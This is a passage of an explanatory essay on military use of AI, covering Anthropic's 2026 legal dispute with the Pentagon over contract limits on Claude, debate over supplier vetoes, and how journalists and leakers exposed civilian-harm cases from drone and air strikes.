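Maven continued after Google withdrew because other companies took over the work. In February 2025 Google also dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The protest changed which company supplied the software for a few years but put no lasting limit on what the military could do with it.

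### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to stay a supplier while keeping limits on use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms for the military barred the use of its language model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute began when the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 for a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

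Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI can do when they wrote surveillance law. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. The Pentagon also said it had no interest in either use. A spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* said mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore had similar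 stated aims but disagreed about whether a supplier could write the limits into a contract.

When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. That label is traditionally associated with foreign adversaries, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws.

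Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already blocked the measures temporarily in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. On 27 August 2026, she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She added that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals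 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The two courts' factual findings conflict less than their results. Lin found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running on the military's systems. The Washington majority was concerned with how the company designs the model before delivery. A supplier that cannot change the version in use can still decide what the next version will refuse to do.

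Lin's ruling remains in effect, but the Washington ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude and to stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

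### Should a company hold a veto?

Thayer (2026), a critic of Anthropic, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to sell to it, including to the military. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for a think tank aligned with Trump, he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of its product after the military has come to depend on it, because a commander can't plan an operation around software that might be blocked.

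A company veto is also open to a democratic objection, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A company could use its veto to please investors or a foreign customer, and Google's reversal shows that it can also drop its own limits when it chooses.

Supplier limits can be justified because the company may know best where its product fails, and no statute sets specific limits on AI in targeting. If a limit is written into the contract before delivery, the military is also free to look elsewhere. That seems reasonable for both sides, whereas a hidden restriction, or one the company could add during an operation, would not be. But if a use is dangerous enough to forbid, a law that binds every supplier is better than one company's terms.

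The outcome of the case will make little difference to kill lists, because neither of Anthropic's limits covers software that ranks suspects abroad. A limit that covered such software would be hard to enforce because, according to Lin's order, the company can't see how the military uses Claude.

### Who brought the cases to light?

Journalists, leakers, relatives and campaigners uncovered most of the cases that are well documented in the public record. The table covers eight of these and a ninth that the government disclosed itself.

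| Case | Who made the main facts public |
|---|---|
| Al-Majalah, Yemen, 2009 | A Yemeni journalist and Amnesty International, then a leaked US cable |
| Ahmad Zaidan's SKYNET score, 2012 | Edward Snowden's leak |
| Operation Haymaker, Afghanistan, 2012–2013 | Leaked military slides |
| Murders by Colombian soldiers, mainly 2002–2008 | Families and the press, then a tribunal |
| Air strikes in Iraq and Syria, 2014–2018 | A reporter, using the Pentagon's own records |
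| Two hostages killed in Pakistan, 2015 | The White House |
| Attack on a politician in Aden, 2015 | BuzzFeed News |
| Drone strike in Kabul, 2021 | Journalists who visited the house |
| Lavender, Gaza, from 2023 | Israeli officers who spoke to reporters |

The table is not a fair sample of all mistakes, because it can't include errors that an inspector general describes only in a secret report. But the public can't judge the quality of secret reviews, and in Kabul the first official account was wrong and went uncorrected until reporters challenged it.

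Finding out who carried out a strike can depend on journalists, human rights groups and leaks, as it did at al-Majalah in Yemen. In December 2009 American cruise missiles hit a settlement there and killed 41 civilians, according to a Yemeni parliamentary inquiry. Yemen's government said its own forces had carried out the attack. Abdulelah Haider Shaye, a Yemeni journalist, visited the site and reported American involvement, and Amnesty International published photographs of missile parts in 2010. A leaked diplomatic cable then showed President Saleh telling an American general, "We'll continue saying the bombs are ours, not yours."

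Outside monitors can also expose errors that officials already know about. In March 2019 Amnesty International challenged US Africa Command's claim that it had killed no civilians in Somalia. The command then reviewed its files and admitted in April that a 2018 strike had killed two civilians. Its staff had established this earlier but had not told headquarters.

Press reports can also change policy, but they can't ensure that the next government keeps the change. The Pentagon began its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm after the reporting on Kabul and on Iraq and Syria. Three years later, a new defense secretary moved to close the center the plan had created.

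### The cost to leakers and reporters

Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, pleaded guilty in 2021 to giving a reporter secret documents about drone warfare and received 45 months in prison. Chelsea Manning, the soldier who leaked the diplomatic cables, received 35 years and served about seven before President Obama shortened her sentence. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 and faces espionage charges in the United States.

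Governments have legitimate reasons to punish leaks, because a leaked file can expose an informant or warn a target. But American law does not let a defendant argue that the public needed to know, so Hale could not have avoided conviction by proving that his documents exposed wrongful killings. An employee can legally complain to an inspector general or an intelligence committee, but must then rely on officials and committees whose results are secret.

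Reporters near the strikes can face prison too. A Yemeni court sentenced Shaye to five years in January 2011 on charges of helping al-Qaeda, which he and press freedom groups rejected. Saleh was preparing to pardon him when Obama telephoned to express concern about his release, and Shaye stayed in prison until 2013. The White House denied that the call had anything to do with his reporting.
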